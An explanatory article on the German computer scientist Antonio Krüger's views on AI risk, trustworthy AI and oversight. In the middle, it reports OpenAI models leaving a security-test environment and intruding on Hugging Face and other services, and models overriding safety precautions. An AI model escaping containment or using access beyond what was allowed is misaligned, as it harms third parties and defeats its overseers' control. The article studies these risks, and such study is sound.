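# Antonio Krüger on AI risk, trustworthy AI and European regulation

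## Who Antonio Krüger is and what his seat on the report's panel means

Antonio Krüger (born 1967) is a German computer scientist, chief executive of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and a professor at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. Since 2024 he has held Germany's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific assessment of the most capable AI systems and their dangers. The British government commissioned the report in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it.

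Krüger researches human-machine interaction, or how people and computers work together. His official profile, DFKI's *Antonio Krüger*, lists his fields as intelligent user interfaces, user modelling (working out what a user knows and wants), cognitive sciences and ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday surroundings). It lists AI safety separately, among the topics he discusses with the media, along with industrial AI and Europe's competitiveness. So he speaks about AI risk as a senior computer scientist and the head of a large institute, not as a specialist in, for example, how to keep very capable systems under control.

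He studied at Saarland University and received his doctorate there in 1999. According to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he was managing director of an institute for geoinformatics from 2006 to 2009, then took up his chair in Saarbrücken and until 2018 also directed DFKI's Innovative Retail Laboratory. AIDAQ's speaker biography, *Dr Antonio Krüger*, adds that he set up the university's media informatics degree in 2010 and co-founded Eyeled, a Saarbrücken technology company. DFKI's supervisory board appointed him to lead the institute on 7 November 2019, according to DFKI's announcement at the time. The board and his predecessor, Jana Koehler, had agreed to cancel her appointment as managing director, and she became head of a new research area at the institute. He still leads DFKI's research department for cognitive assistants.

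Before he joined the international panel, Krüger sat on the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI, whose full title included both "social responsibility" and the technology's economic, social and ecological potential. Bundestag inquiry commissions seat outside experts beside members of parliament and exist to recommend policy, which the international panel is not allowed to do.

### The institute he runs

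DFKI has operated since 1988 as a non-profit public-private partnership and is legally a limited company. According to DFKI's *AI for Society* (2025), it had about 1,560 staff from more than 76 countries in July 2025, with sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt, laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck, and a branch in Trier. An issue of the institute's newsletter lists 28 research departments, nine competence centres and eight "living labs", DFKI's term for its test sites. The work ranges from language and image understanding to robotics and IT security, and most of it aims to produce prototypes and software functions that a company or public office can take over. DFKI describes its goal as "human-centric AI".

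DFKI's owners are mostly companies. An undated DFKI profile lists Accenture, Airbus, BMW, Daimler, Deutsche Börse and Deutsche Telekom among the shareholders. The state also helps oversee it. DFKI reported that in November 2022 its supervisory board elected Ferri Abolhassan, a Deutsche Telekom manager, as chairman and a state secretary from Saarland's economics ministry as his deputy.

DFKI has no institutional base funding and depends on winning project grants and contracts for both its existence and its growth, according to its own entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2025). Its public funders include the European Union and the federal research ministry. By DFKI's count, its yearly financial volume rose from €56.6 million in 2019 to an estimated €82.8 million in 2022, an increase of almost half in Krüger's first three years. The register entry also describes steady contact with federal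 ministries at all levels.

When Krüger asks for public investment in research on trustworthy AI, he is asking for money that his own institute would compete for. His calls for funding therefore need support from something other than his standing. Directors of research institutes everywhere are in the same position, and it is not evidence that he is wrong or insincere.

### The report and its editions

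The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present backed a shared scientific account of advanced AI. It has led to five publications so far.

- May 2024, the interim report. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, credits 75 experts and lists Krüger by name as the panel member for Germany.
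- January 2025, the first full report. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, credits 96 experts, and Krüger's name again stands beside Germany's.
- October 2025, a first "key update" on new capabilities and what they imply for risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, refer readers to a web page for the panel's membership, so his name is not in the text.
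- November 2025, a second key update, on safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, also give the membership only by a link.
- 3 February 2026, the second full report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) print the nominating countries without the nominees, but Krüger is in the full author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Krüger was Germany's nominee on the British government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, when officials last revised it on 4 July 2025. Two short DFKI notices, *First key update to the AI Safety Report* and *Second key update to the AI Safety Report*, say that he contributed to each update as the German representative, but neither quotes him.

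When the first update came out, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report had proved too slow. No further edition or update appears to have followed by early December 2026. The series is easy to confuse with the preliminary report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which came out on 1 July 2026 and which Xinhua covered in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, but it is a separate body with 40 members of its own, according to the UN's *Panel Members*.

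In January 2025, DFKI's *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit* introduced Krüger as one of the "96 AI experts involved". That figure covers everyone who contributed to the report, namely the chair, the writers, the senior advisers and the panel. The panel had 33 members, from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. DFKI's profile of Krüger has since given the same figure of 96 for the 2026 edition, for which Bengio and colleagues count more than 100 contributors.

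### What a panel member does

The British government published the rules on 1 February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give nearly all the power to the chair, Bengio, who decides on the scope, picks the writers, and has the final say on the content, including the wording. Governments each nominate one member of the panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat then seek a consensus among its members. If they fail, Bengio decides, and a member who still disagrees with the near-final text can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a section headed "Differing views".

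The British government wrote these procedures for the first report and its interim version, with a review due before any further reports. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same process for the 2026 edition, with more layers. A writing team of over 30 people produced the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", and they say the panel "provided technical feedback only".

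Krüger advises on the text but is not in the writing group of any edition, and he does not vouch for each sentence. Every edition carries a disclaimer. Up to October 2025, it said that the report does not represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Since November 2025, it has said that the report does not *necessarily* represent them. The 2026 report's findings about biological weapons or deceptive models are therefore those of Bengio's team, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to Krüger, even though his name is in the author list.

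Two other researchers working in Germany were more closely involved in the 2026 edition. Maksym Andriushchenko, as one of three chapter leads, oversaw the sections on what AI can do now and may do soon, and Bernhard Schölkopf was a senior adviser, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio, as chair, appoints people to such roles, whereas the German government gave Krüger his seat.

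According to the British government's list, panel members also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", a task separate from drafting. This explains a good part of the record. DFKI issued a press release with a few sentences from Krüger for each of the two full editions, and making those comments was part of his role on the panel.

The report is written for governments but makes no policy recommendations. Neutrality on policy is one of its founding principles, and Bengio and colleagues describe the aim as gathering evidence to support informed policymaking. They also note that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Evidence alone does not settle how to balance these risks, which is a political choice. There is probably a diplomatic reason as well. The panel has included nominees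 from China, the European Union, Saudi Arabia and, until 2025, the United States, which is missing from the 2026 list. These governments would find it far easier to agree on a summary of research than on a law. Because the report makes no recommendations, Krüger's policy demands, such as his call for a German AI safety institute, are his own.

### Three terms

The report covers general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. This includes the models behind chatbots, as well as AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with little supervision. It excludes a program that only checks welds on a production line. DFKI builds many specialized systems of that kind, so when Krüger says "AI" he may mean either kind.

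Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The two overlap but are different. A system could escape control and do serious but limited damage, and people who fully control their AI could use it to make a weapon that causes an existential catastrophe. So if someone doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, we cannot infer their view on loss of control, and the reverse is also true.

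All three main editions of the report list loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability. A speaker who warns of malfunctioning AI could therefore mean a chatbot that invents a court case or a system that evades its operators. According to Bengio's interim report, researchers dispute how likely loss of control is.

The report's scope has also changed. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition leaves these out and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, so Krüger's comments on the two editions are about rather different documents.

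### Where his views are on record

Krüger has not published a long treatment of AI risk. The evidence of his views is scattered, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

DFKI's press releases are the most convenient source for Krüger's views, but also the least detailed. Each contains a handful of quoted sentences, chosen by a press office for a particular day. These are good evidence of what he was willing to put his name to, but the surrounding text is mostly DFKI's summary of somebody else's report. The January 2025 release, for instance, mentions a possible loss of human control as a controversial point, but it does so outside the quotation marks, so it would be wrong to attribute the remark to Krüger. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* also alternates between his words and the institute's. Because the releases quote him so briefly, the absence of a topic is little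 evidence of what he thinks about it.

Guest articles under Krüger's own name are stronger evidence of his views. He chooses the subject and has room to give reasons, so they are the best place to look for his arguments and not just his conclusions. Interviews are the next best source. A journalist can ask about subjects he would not have raised himself, including extinction, but his answer depends on how the question was phrased, editors shorten it, and the English wording is often a translator's.

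Recordings of talks and panel discussions give Krüger's exact words, but he has little time to explain them. At the DLD conference in Munich, for example, he shared the stage with five other people, according to DLD's *Antonio Krüger*. A phrase he uses once in that setting may not reflect a settled view. If he uses it again a year later in an article, it is fair to call it a position, so the date and occasion of each statement matter almost as much as its wording.

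## Which AI risks he takes most seriously, and what he says about extinction

In his recorded statements, Krüger worries most about AI that works badly in everyday use. He has said very little about extinction, and almost none of his reasons are on record. He has said more about what he thinks an AI system is, and his view of the risks seems to be based on that.

### AI as a tool

The explanation comes from *The AI companion*, an undated interview in Diplomatisches Magazin, most likely from late 2021 or 2022. Krüger mentions the DAX 40, the German share index that had only 30 members until September 2021. He also describes the EU's AI Act as a bill that the European Parliament was still debating, and Parliament settled its position in June 2023. Neither he nor the interviewer mentions ChatGPT, even when they discuss machine creativity.

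The interviewer reminded Krüger that a Professor Steinbuch had said fifty years earlier that computers could only ever be "partial intelligence amplifiers", and asked whether this would change. Krüger thought the description still held. Pliers amplify force, a car amplifies mobility, and a computer amplifies intelligence in particular fields. AI already outperformed people in some of those fields, which didn't alarm him because a tool is supposed to extend what people can do. People set the purposes. He said a machine can recognise and imitate emotions, but it has sensors but no sensory experience. It can produce texts, but it "does not pursue any goals or content plans and has no will".

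He was answering a question about creativity, empathy and humour, not control or catastrophe, so it would be unfair to treat one sentence as his argument against extinction risk. It matters here because it is his clearest statement on goals and will, and many people who find extinction far-fetched reason the same way: a tool has no desires, so it will not act against its owner.

The dangers he named in the same interview come from people using AI as a tool, and can arise even when it works well. He thought it right to strongly regulate facial recognition in public spaces and important to outlaw AI in autonomous weapons internationally.

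### The ComputerBase interview of June 2023

Extinction came up explicitly in an interview Krüger gave to ComputerBase, a German technology site, in June 2023. Two weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Bengio, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The interview's title, which translates as "Why AI will not wipe out humanity and how open source helps", appears in the university's announcement of 15 June, Saarland Informatics Campus' *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023). The announcement does not quote Krüger. Apart from the title, it has only one sentence on the subjects covered, which are which risks really exist in the age of ChatGPT and image generators, and what regulation would make sense. Editors usually write titles, and this one could fit either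 the view that extinction is impossible or the view that it is a distraction from nearer problems. Without the text of the interview, it is unclear which of these views Krüger argued for, if either.

The Saarland Informatics Campus notice *Künstliche Intelligenz und die Gefahr für den Menschen* (2019) invited people to question Krüger about cyborgs, replicants and intelligent machines. It shows that audiences were asking him such questions well before ChatGPT, but it doesn't include his answers.

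### Faulty systems and their "creeping influence"

Krüger made his most direct statement about risk on 29 January 2025, when the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. The press service idw carried the German release, *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris*, and DFKI published an English version. Krüger called the report a good and comprehensive assessment and said, "I see the greatest danger in faulty AI systems." He added that systems that do not function in our interests could have "a creeping influence on society" because they are an important part of everyday life.

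Krüger's second sentence is about systems that do not work in *our* interests, so "faulty" here covers more than systems that fail to do what their makers intended. A video feed that keeps teenagers awake until two in the morning, for example, may be a commercial success without serving their interests. He did not say whether he had such cases in mind. The examples around the quotation, which come from DFKI's summary of the report, are invented facts, missing context, and bias that arises because developers train models mostly on English-language data.

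An example with made-up numbers may help explain why small faults could be the greatest danger. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot in one year whether they are entitled to housing benefit, and it gives 2% of them, or 20,000 people, the wrong answer. It wrongly tells half of them that they qualify. They apply, the office turns them down, and the mistake comes to light. It wrongly tells the other 10,000 that they don't qualify, and most of them never apply. If each would have received €200 a month, together they lose up to €24 million a year, with no rejected applications or complaints to reveal the mistake.

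Human advisers also make mistakes, perhaps at a rate above 2%, but one adviser's misunderstanding stays in one office, and a colleague may get it right. A widely used model can repeat the same mistake everywhere, so the errors do not cancel out. The mistakes that survive are the ones nobody notices, so "creeping" is a fair description.

The effect gets worse if people lose the ability to catch the errors. In its summary of the 2026 report, DFKI mentions evidence that doctors who had used AI assistance became less attentive and less able to detect tumours. This evidence complicates the view of AI as a tool. Krüger told Diplomatisches Magazin that reasoning and the final decision remain tasks for humans, but these doctors had become worse at making the final decision, even though it was still theirs to make.

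Some evidence therefore supports Krüger's diagnosis, at least for the mechanism, but it does not settle whether creeping harm is a greater danger than sudden harm. He asserted that ranking in one sentence and did not compare creeping harm with, for example, biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

A few months later, BR24, the news service of Bavaria's public broadcaster, interviewed him for its television programme *Possoch klärt* on whether AI is killing our future. He said no, according to a Saarland University (2025) notice dated 05/03/2025, probably meaning 3 May. The only reason quoted in the notice is economic: AI has great potential to create value, in Europe too. This may be right, but it has little to do with extinction. Nuclear power stations also create value, yet they can still melt down. The question could also have covered jobs, schools or democracy, so his "no" is weak evidence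 of what he thinks about human survival.

### Does a system need a will to escape control?

People who view AI as a tool often argue that humans will stay in charge of it because AI systems have no will of their own, and only something with a will would act against the people in charge of it. Krüger has said that AI systems have no will of their own, but he has not made the full argument in this form.

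The first step is plausible if "will" means wanting something as people and animals do. The second step does not hold, because a target and a means of acting are enough for a system to counteract what a person does. A thermostat wants nothing, but if you open the window in winter, it will keep the heating on until you change the setting. Thermostats are harmless because they can do so little. A system with a harder task and wider means, such as a web browser, passwords and the ability to write programs, has many more ways to reach its target, including some its owner would have forbidden if anyone had thought of them.

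When Krüger gave the magazine interview, the text generators people knew produced an answer on request and then stopped, so "does not pursue any goals" was a reasonable description. Developers have since built such models into agents. In the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz describes the core of an agent as a loop of "plan, act, observe, correct". A system running that loop returns to its task after each failure and tries something else. It is equally hard to stop whether or not this is called pursuing a goal.

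In July 2026, OpenAI models left the restricted environment of a security test and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also intruded on the systems of four other online services, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Hackerangriff von OpenAI umfangreicher als bislang bekannt* (2026). According to the Max Planck Society, the models were trying to solve the test and wrongly assumed that Hugging Face held information that would help. This account explains the intrusion by the assigned task alone, without assuming that the models wanted freedom or power.

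Andreas Dengel, a colleague of Krüger's who directs DFKI's site in Kaiserslautern, spoke to the news agency dpa-AFX about a series of such incidents in August 2026, in an article that BÖRSE ONLINE carried. Dengel said that nobody could say the AI had acted consciously, and that it had no human understanding of what a breakout was. He said its aim was to solve the task, not to break out. He sees the danger in goals that people formulate too loosely or without moral limits, because a system can then find loopholes and shortcuts. His premise about machines is close to Krüger's, and he concludes that "we do have to worry".

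Krüger's side has a good reply, though he has not made it publicly. People at OpenAI chose the task, supplied the tools and set up the environment that failed to contain the model. The Max Planck Society still maintains that such models "remain tools, not autonomous actors", and Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems argues there that a model on its own is passive and gets its capacity to act from the platform around it. On this view, the intrusion was a serious fault in a badly secured product. It would then be an example of what Krüger warned about in January 2025, AI that does not function in our interests, and the remedy would be better engineering and clear responsibility. Nor did people lose control for good. *"Aufsehenerregend": Warum der OpenAI-Hack die Branche aufschreckt* (Kipper, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, so the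 incident falls short of what the International AI Safety Report calls loss of control.

This reply seems right about responsibility and about talk of a machine's "will" explaining nothing here. But it is reassuring only if people can keep noticing such faults and stopping them in time. The Max Planck Society also reports that models are getting harder to keep inside test environments because they have become very good at overriding safety precautions on their own. Even if we call them tools, we still don't know how long people will be able to contain them.

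Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from this problem. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), he argued that if we build systems more powerful than humans, and can neither control them nor guarantee that they behave safely, we lose any say over our own existence, as chimpanzees have lost theirs to us. His argument does not depend on AI having a will or consciousness. A critic would have to argue either that such powerful systems will not exist or that someone can guarantee their behaviour.

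Krüger and Russell are fairly close on guarantees. Krüger told Diplomatisches Magazin that AI for critical decisions should be able to guarantee its functionality, and his technical programme aims at that. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Russell wants no artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people in all areas, until developers know how to make it safe. In a statement on his DFKI page, Krüger calls the advance of AI "unstoppable" and says that the key to responsible AI lies in research. He offers no argument that it is unstoppable. If he is right, waiting is not an option and safety research has to succeed before such AI arrives, but if he is wrong, he is ruling out a safeguard that might work.

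The reports that Krüger advised on do not settle the dispute between him and Russell. Both are in the author list of the October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, though Russell takes extinction very seriously and Krüger has said next to nothing about it. The January 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that the AI of the time lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, and wide disagreement about the following years. On the 2026 edition, DFKI wrote that people have less control over the actions of AI agents, which makes unreliability a bigger problem, though agents still failed at tasks with many steps. It also wrote that cyberattacks using AI were not yet fully autonomous. The Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody had ordered, happened five months later.

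Krüger's "faulty AI systems" could include loss of control, since the report counts it as a malfunction, but his next sentence describes slow effects in daily life instead. Those effects could also lead to loss of control if people hand over more and more decisions and gradually lose the skill to check them. They could then be unable to take control back, even without a dramatic incident or a machine with goals of its own. Krüger has not drawn that conclusion, but his "creeping influence" is closer to it than to the view that AI is an ordinary tool.

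### Has his view shifted?

DFKI reacted quickly to the July incident. *Saarbrücker Experte besorgt über autonomen Hackerangriff von OpenAI-KI* (2026), a Saarland Informatics Campus notice of 23 July, reports concern at DFKI in Saarbrücken and the view there that the incident had to be a wake-up call for politics and society. The notice does not name the expert in its headline. Krüger is an obvious guess because he works in Saarbrücken and often speaks for the institute, but so do other DFKI researchers. The wake-up call remark can therefore be attributed only to an unnamed DFKI expert, unless the original report shows otherwise.

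Like Dengel, Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, has spoken under his own name. Elena Müller interviewed him at the IJCAI conference in Bremen and reports in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards* that he warned that highly capable systems are going into use before society has established safeguards and meaningful oversight. Neither his warning nor Dengel's is about extinction or shows what Krüger thinks.

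His own tone had changed a little before the summer. In January 2025 he spoke of creeping influence. In February 2026 he told DFKI's press office that "AI safety is becoming increasingly important", asked for a national safety institute, and complained that AI still had no "airbag", by which he meant a reliable mechanism that protects people before major damage occurs. The safer reading is that he became more urgent about safety in general. He may also have begun to worry more about sudden events, since an airbag protects against a crash rather than creeping harm, but he did not say what damage he meant. The evidence for either reading is two short sets of quotations, each tied to the report that had just appeared.

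It is unknown whether the events of 2026 changed his mind about extinction. The subject reached a wide German public that autumn. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) reported on 14 September that a growing number of AI developers were warning that AI could wipe out humanity, while other experts thought this exaggerated. No statement by Krüger on either side has surfaced from September to early December 2026.

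Krüger is not known to have estimated the probability of extinction. Russell, by contrast, said yes when Handelsblatt asked whether it was as high as 50%, and cited an estimate of 5 to 50% by Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive. Krüger is also not known to have signed an open letter on AI risk, and his DFKI page mentions none. He may still have signed one, because the largest of these letters have thousands of signatories and few people list them on a profile page.

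## How he thinks AI can be made reliable

If faulty systems are the main danger, as Krüger said in January 2025, the answer is mostly better engineering. He calls the research field that works on this "Trusted AI". His fullest outline of it is one paragraph in *Making Germany AI-proof in the years to come*, a December 2023 article for the blog of the SPD Economic Forum, a business association close to Germany's Social Democrats. He names four lines of work: AI systems with built-in guarantees, outside tools that analyse them, people's understanding of them, and people's interaction with them. According to DFKI's *Trustworthy AI*, the institute's centre CERTAIN uses almost the same four headings, so the programme is probably as much DFKI's as his own.

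### When users can judge the result

Krüger had explained the problem 18 months earlier in the Handelsblatt Journal, a business supplement. You can use a hair dryer without knowing how a power station works, Krüger (2022) wrote in *KI-Standort Deutschland*, but you need to know how to handle the dryer to get the hairstyle you want. Speech recognition is similar. You know what you said, so you can check the text on the screen, and nothing is sent until you approve it. He calls this "human in the loop", meaning that a person in the decision chain can approve or veto a result.

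A self-driving car must brake or steer at once, with no time to consult anyone, so its passengers trust it as blindly as people on a train trust the driver. The train driver has a selfish reason to be careful, because the driver is usually the first victim of an accident, but Krüger wrote that a machine has no notion of self-interest.

He therefore asked researchers for systems that reach a guaranteed level of performance and that users can understand. In his view, users need to follow what a tool does now so they can work out what to expect from it later, but they don't need to understand the mathematics of neural networks. He thought this kind of transparency could become as much a European trademark as data protection.

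His contrast involves two separate things, the ability to judge a result and the time to do so. ChatGPT, released five months later, fits neither of his examples. Someone who asks a chatbot about housing benefit has plenty of time but usually doesn't know the answer, so a veto is of little use to them. Many of the "creeping" faults he later warned about are also ones that users have time to check but lack the knowledge to spot. Reliability in these cases depends mostly on the other parts of his programme.

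### Built-in guarantees and neurosymbolic AI

Krüger favours neurosymbolic AI, which he also calls "neuro-explicit". In January 2025 he told DFKI's press office that systems combining "data-driven building blocks and formalized world knowledge" could greatly improve reliability.

Alexander Koller, a computational linguist in Saarbrücken, explained the idea in Saarland University's *Research Training Group is forging new paths in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the first wave of AI, programmers wrote down rules and facts, but the world is too complex for anyone to write enough of them. In the second wave, neural networks learned patterns from huge amounts of data. They achieved far more, but nobody can really say why they act as they do. Koller's third wave combines the two approaches. Developers of a self-driving car would build in the traffic rules and the physics of braking on a wet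 road before training it on any data. The car would then need fewer examples, and the developers would know some of the information it relies on. DFKI is a partner in a research group on such models, which the German Research Foundation is funding with about €7.5 million over five years.

Rules can also check the neural network's output, which makes it easier to see what a guarantee is. The following example uses an invented drug and invented numbers.

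1. A neural model reads the notes on a child who weighs 20 kg and proposes a dose of 450 mg.
2. A separate program applies a rule that doctors have written: between 5 and 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. For this child, that means 100 to 200 mg.
3. The program rejects 450 mg and tells the model why.
4. The model proposes 180 mg, and the program accepts it.

If the program has no bugs and every dose must pass through it, the child cannot get a dose outside the coded limits, however badly the neural model performs. Testing the model could not guarantee this, because tests cover only the cases someone tried.

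But the child can still get the wrong dose even when the program applies its rule perfectly. The program accepts 180 mg even if the right dose is 110 mg. If the child has weak kidneys and needs 80 mg, but nobody wrote a rule about kidneys, the program accepts the harmful 180 mg and rejects the correct 80 mg. If a nurse mistakenly enters the weight as 50 kg, the upper limit rises to 500 mg and the program accepts the original 450 mg.

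The explanation is partial too. The program can output the reason it refused 450 mg, but not the reason the model proposed 180 mg. Krüger wrote in 2023 that neuro-explicit models make the results of deep learning "explainable and comprehensible", but in this design that is true only of the part that consists of rules.

Guarantees for robots have the same limit. In DFKI's VeryHuman project, researchers model how a humanoid robot walks and try to prove mathematically that it stays stable. Such a proof can only cover the situations included in the model, although DFKI describes it as proof of safe behaviour "in any situation".

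### Testing from outside

When nobody can prove how a system will behave, testers can at least measure its behaviour. In January 2025 DFKI cited *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether language models are equally safe in different languages. Krüger was not one of the researchers, who came from Darmstadt and elsewhere and included several DFKI affiliates. They translated about 15,000 risky prompts from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and gave the resulting 75,000 prompts to about 40 models. Another AI model judged whether each answer was safe, and people checked a sample of its judgments.

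They counted a model as safe if at least 99% of its answers were safe. None of the ten models they studied in depth met this threshold in all five languages. On tax crime, Meta's Llama 3 gave safe answers to every English prompt but to only 67.7% of the Italian ones. But when prompts asked for propaganda, such as a fake news article, Llama 3.1 answered safely 55% of the time in English and 96.5% in German. Average scores hid many of these differences between languages. QwQ scored around 97% in each language, but for about one prompt in ten its answers were not equally safe in all five.

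Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date. The study still shows why outside testing matters to Krüger's argument, since someone who uses only one language would never notice the fault. It also shows that testing cannot set an upper limit on the faults nobody looked for.

MISSION KI is an attempt to make such tests routine. The federal ministry for digital affairs launched the project, and acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, leads it, according to DFKI's *Mission KI Innovation- and Quality Center (IQZ) Kaiserslautern*. The project's main result, a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal, came out on 26 November 2025. Both are for systems below the high-risk threshold, as *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) by VDE, a German technology association, explains. VDE developed the standard with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and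 the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, according to its German release, *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025).

DFKI is not on that list. It has worked on test criteria and tools, especially for high-risk systems, and planned to try them on five medical applications. The finished standard therefore does not cover the critical decisions for which Krüger most wants guarantees. Companies that choose to use it may still catch some of the everyday faults that worry him.

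Interest in testing grew after the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026. Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026) compared AI systems to a school class planning to break into the staff room, and called for audits that keep the systems from reaching solutions in the wrong way. A class that steals the answers will do very well in the exam, so auditors have to check how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

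### The person with the veto

DFKI also cited *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a conceptual paper that draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It argues that an overseer is effective only if they can change what the system does or its effects, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions and attention, and want to reduce the risk. For example, an overseer whose stop button doesn't work fails the first condition, and one whose job is too dull for anyone to stay focused fails the third.

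They then list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, including training, tiredness and time pressure. Some can have unexpected effects, as when staff stop overruling the system because they must write a report each time they do. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, is especially likely when the machine is usually right. Better engineering can therefore weaken the human check, which is awkward for Krüger's programme.

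Sterz and colleagues also describe a more promising arrangement, in which the system offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this made decisions more accurate. The arrangement combines a guarantee with a human decision, much as Krüger wants, although the guarantee is statistical.

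Later work has moved away from relying on a single overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and asks how to make the overseer's job meaningful and motivating. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues propose dividing oversight across an organisation. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct a single report, a developer would watch for a gradual decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer could order retraining. They warn that poor oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and say that agents acting on their own over many steps need new forms of oversight.

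### Can the programme reach general-purpose agents?

There is good evidence for giving explicit rules to agents with a fixed job. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of test tasks for specialised agents, such as one that handles airline bookings. Software could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, nearly always with a simple check. One such rule is that an agent may not cancel a flight the customer has already taken. When the rules were only in the agents' instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Coded checks removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. A likely reason is that a blocked agent learns what it did wrong and tries something else.

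A better model also helps, but it doesn't prevent every violation. On one of the three sets, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%.

The difficulty arises with agents that can do almost anything on a computer. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% stated no requirement precise enough to check. The rest were all for specialised agents. Software can enforce a rule such as "refunds above $50 need approval", but not one as vague as "do nothing unsafe".

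One way round this is to let a neural model judge whether a vague term applies and leave the rest to logic. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a filter for chatbot answers that does this. The filter let through fewer unsafe answers than a language model acting as judge, but refused more harmless requests. Because its first step is a neural judgement, a mistake in that judgement carries through to the verdict.

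Researchers at Krüger's institute acknowledge the problem in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), where they write that a complete set of rules fixed in advance is hardly achievable for increasingly general systems. In their design, GRACE, one module works out which kinds of action are allowed, the agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks the rest. The system can also add rules over time. In their example, a patient tells an AI therapist that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The therapist has a rule that protects location data but none about emergencies, so it does nothing. A human adviser objects, and the system adds a rule that puts reporting the danger above privacy.

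This is a sensible way to learn, but somebody has to see the failure first. That may be acceptable when an agent books the wrong hotel, but much less so when the first failure is a death. Jahn and colleagues have built two proof-of-concept versions, and the full evaluation is still to come.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It aims to give high assurance of safety even for very autonomous and general systems. It needs a formal model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a way to verify that the system complies. One critic responded to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, by asking how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. An agent that talks to people can do harm through what it persuades them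 to do, and nobody has a formal definition of that kind of harm.

A clear rule is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, as the OpenAI models' intrusion at Hugging Face showed. Explicit rules do not make a general-purpose agent safe in general, but they are still worth having because they can block particular acts, such as making large payments or deleting a database.

DFKI launched CERTAIN in September 2023 to develop "functional and other guarantees" for AI systems, according to DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023). The centre now describes its mission as guarantees and certificates for "specific use-cases". Patrick Schramowski, who worked on both GRACE and the language study, describes how to get strong guarantees for autonomous, general-purpose AI as an open research question there. So far the centre has mainly produced research and held meetings, and in 2025 it was developing a training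 programme.

### No "airbag" yet

Krüger told DFKI's press office in February 2026 that "what we don't have yet is an airbag for AI," meaning protection that works before major damage is done.

An airbag protects people after something has already gone wrong, and it opens faster than the driver could react. Taken literally, the comparison means that AI needs protection that still works when the built-in guarantees have failed and a human veto would come too late, which was the problem with the self-driving car in 2022. Krüger is confident that research on trustworthy AI will bring safe AI closer, provided Europe pays for it, but he gave no design or date.

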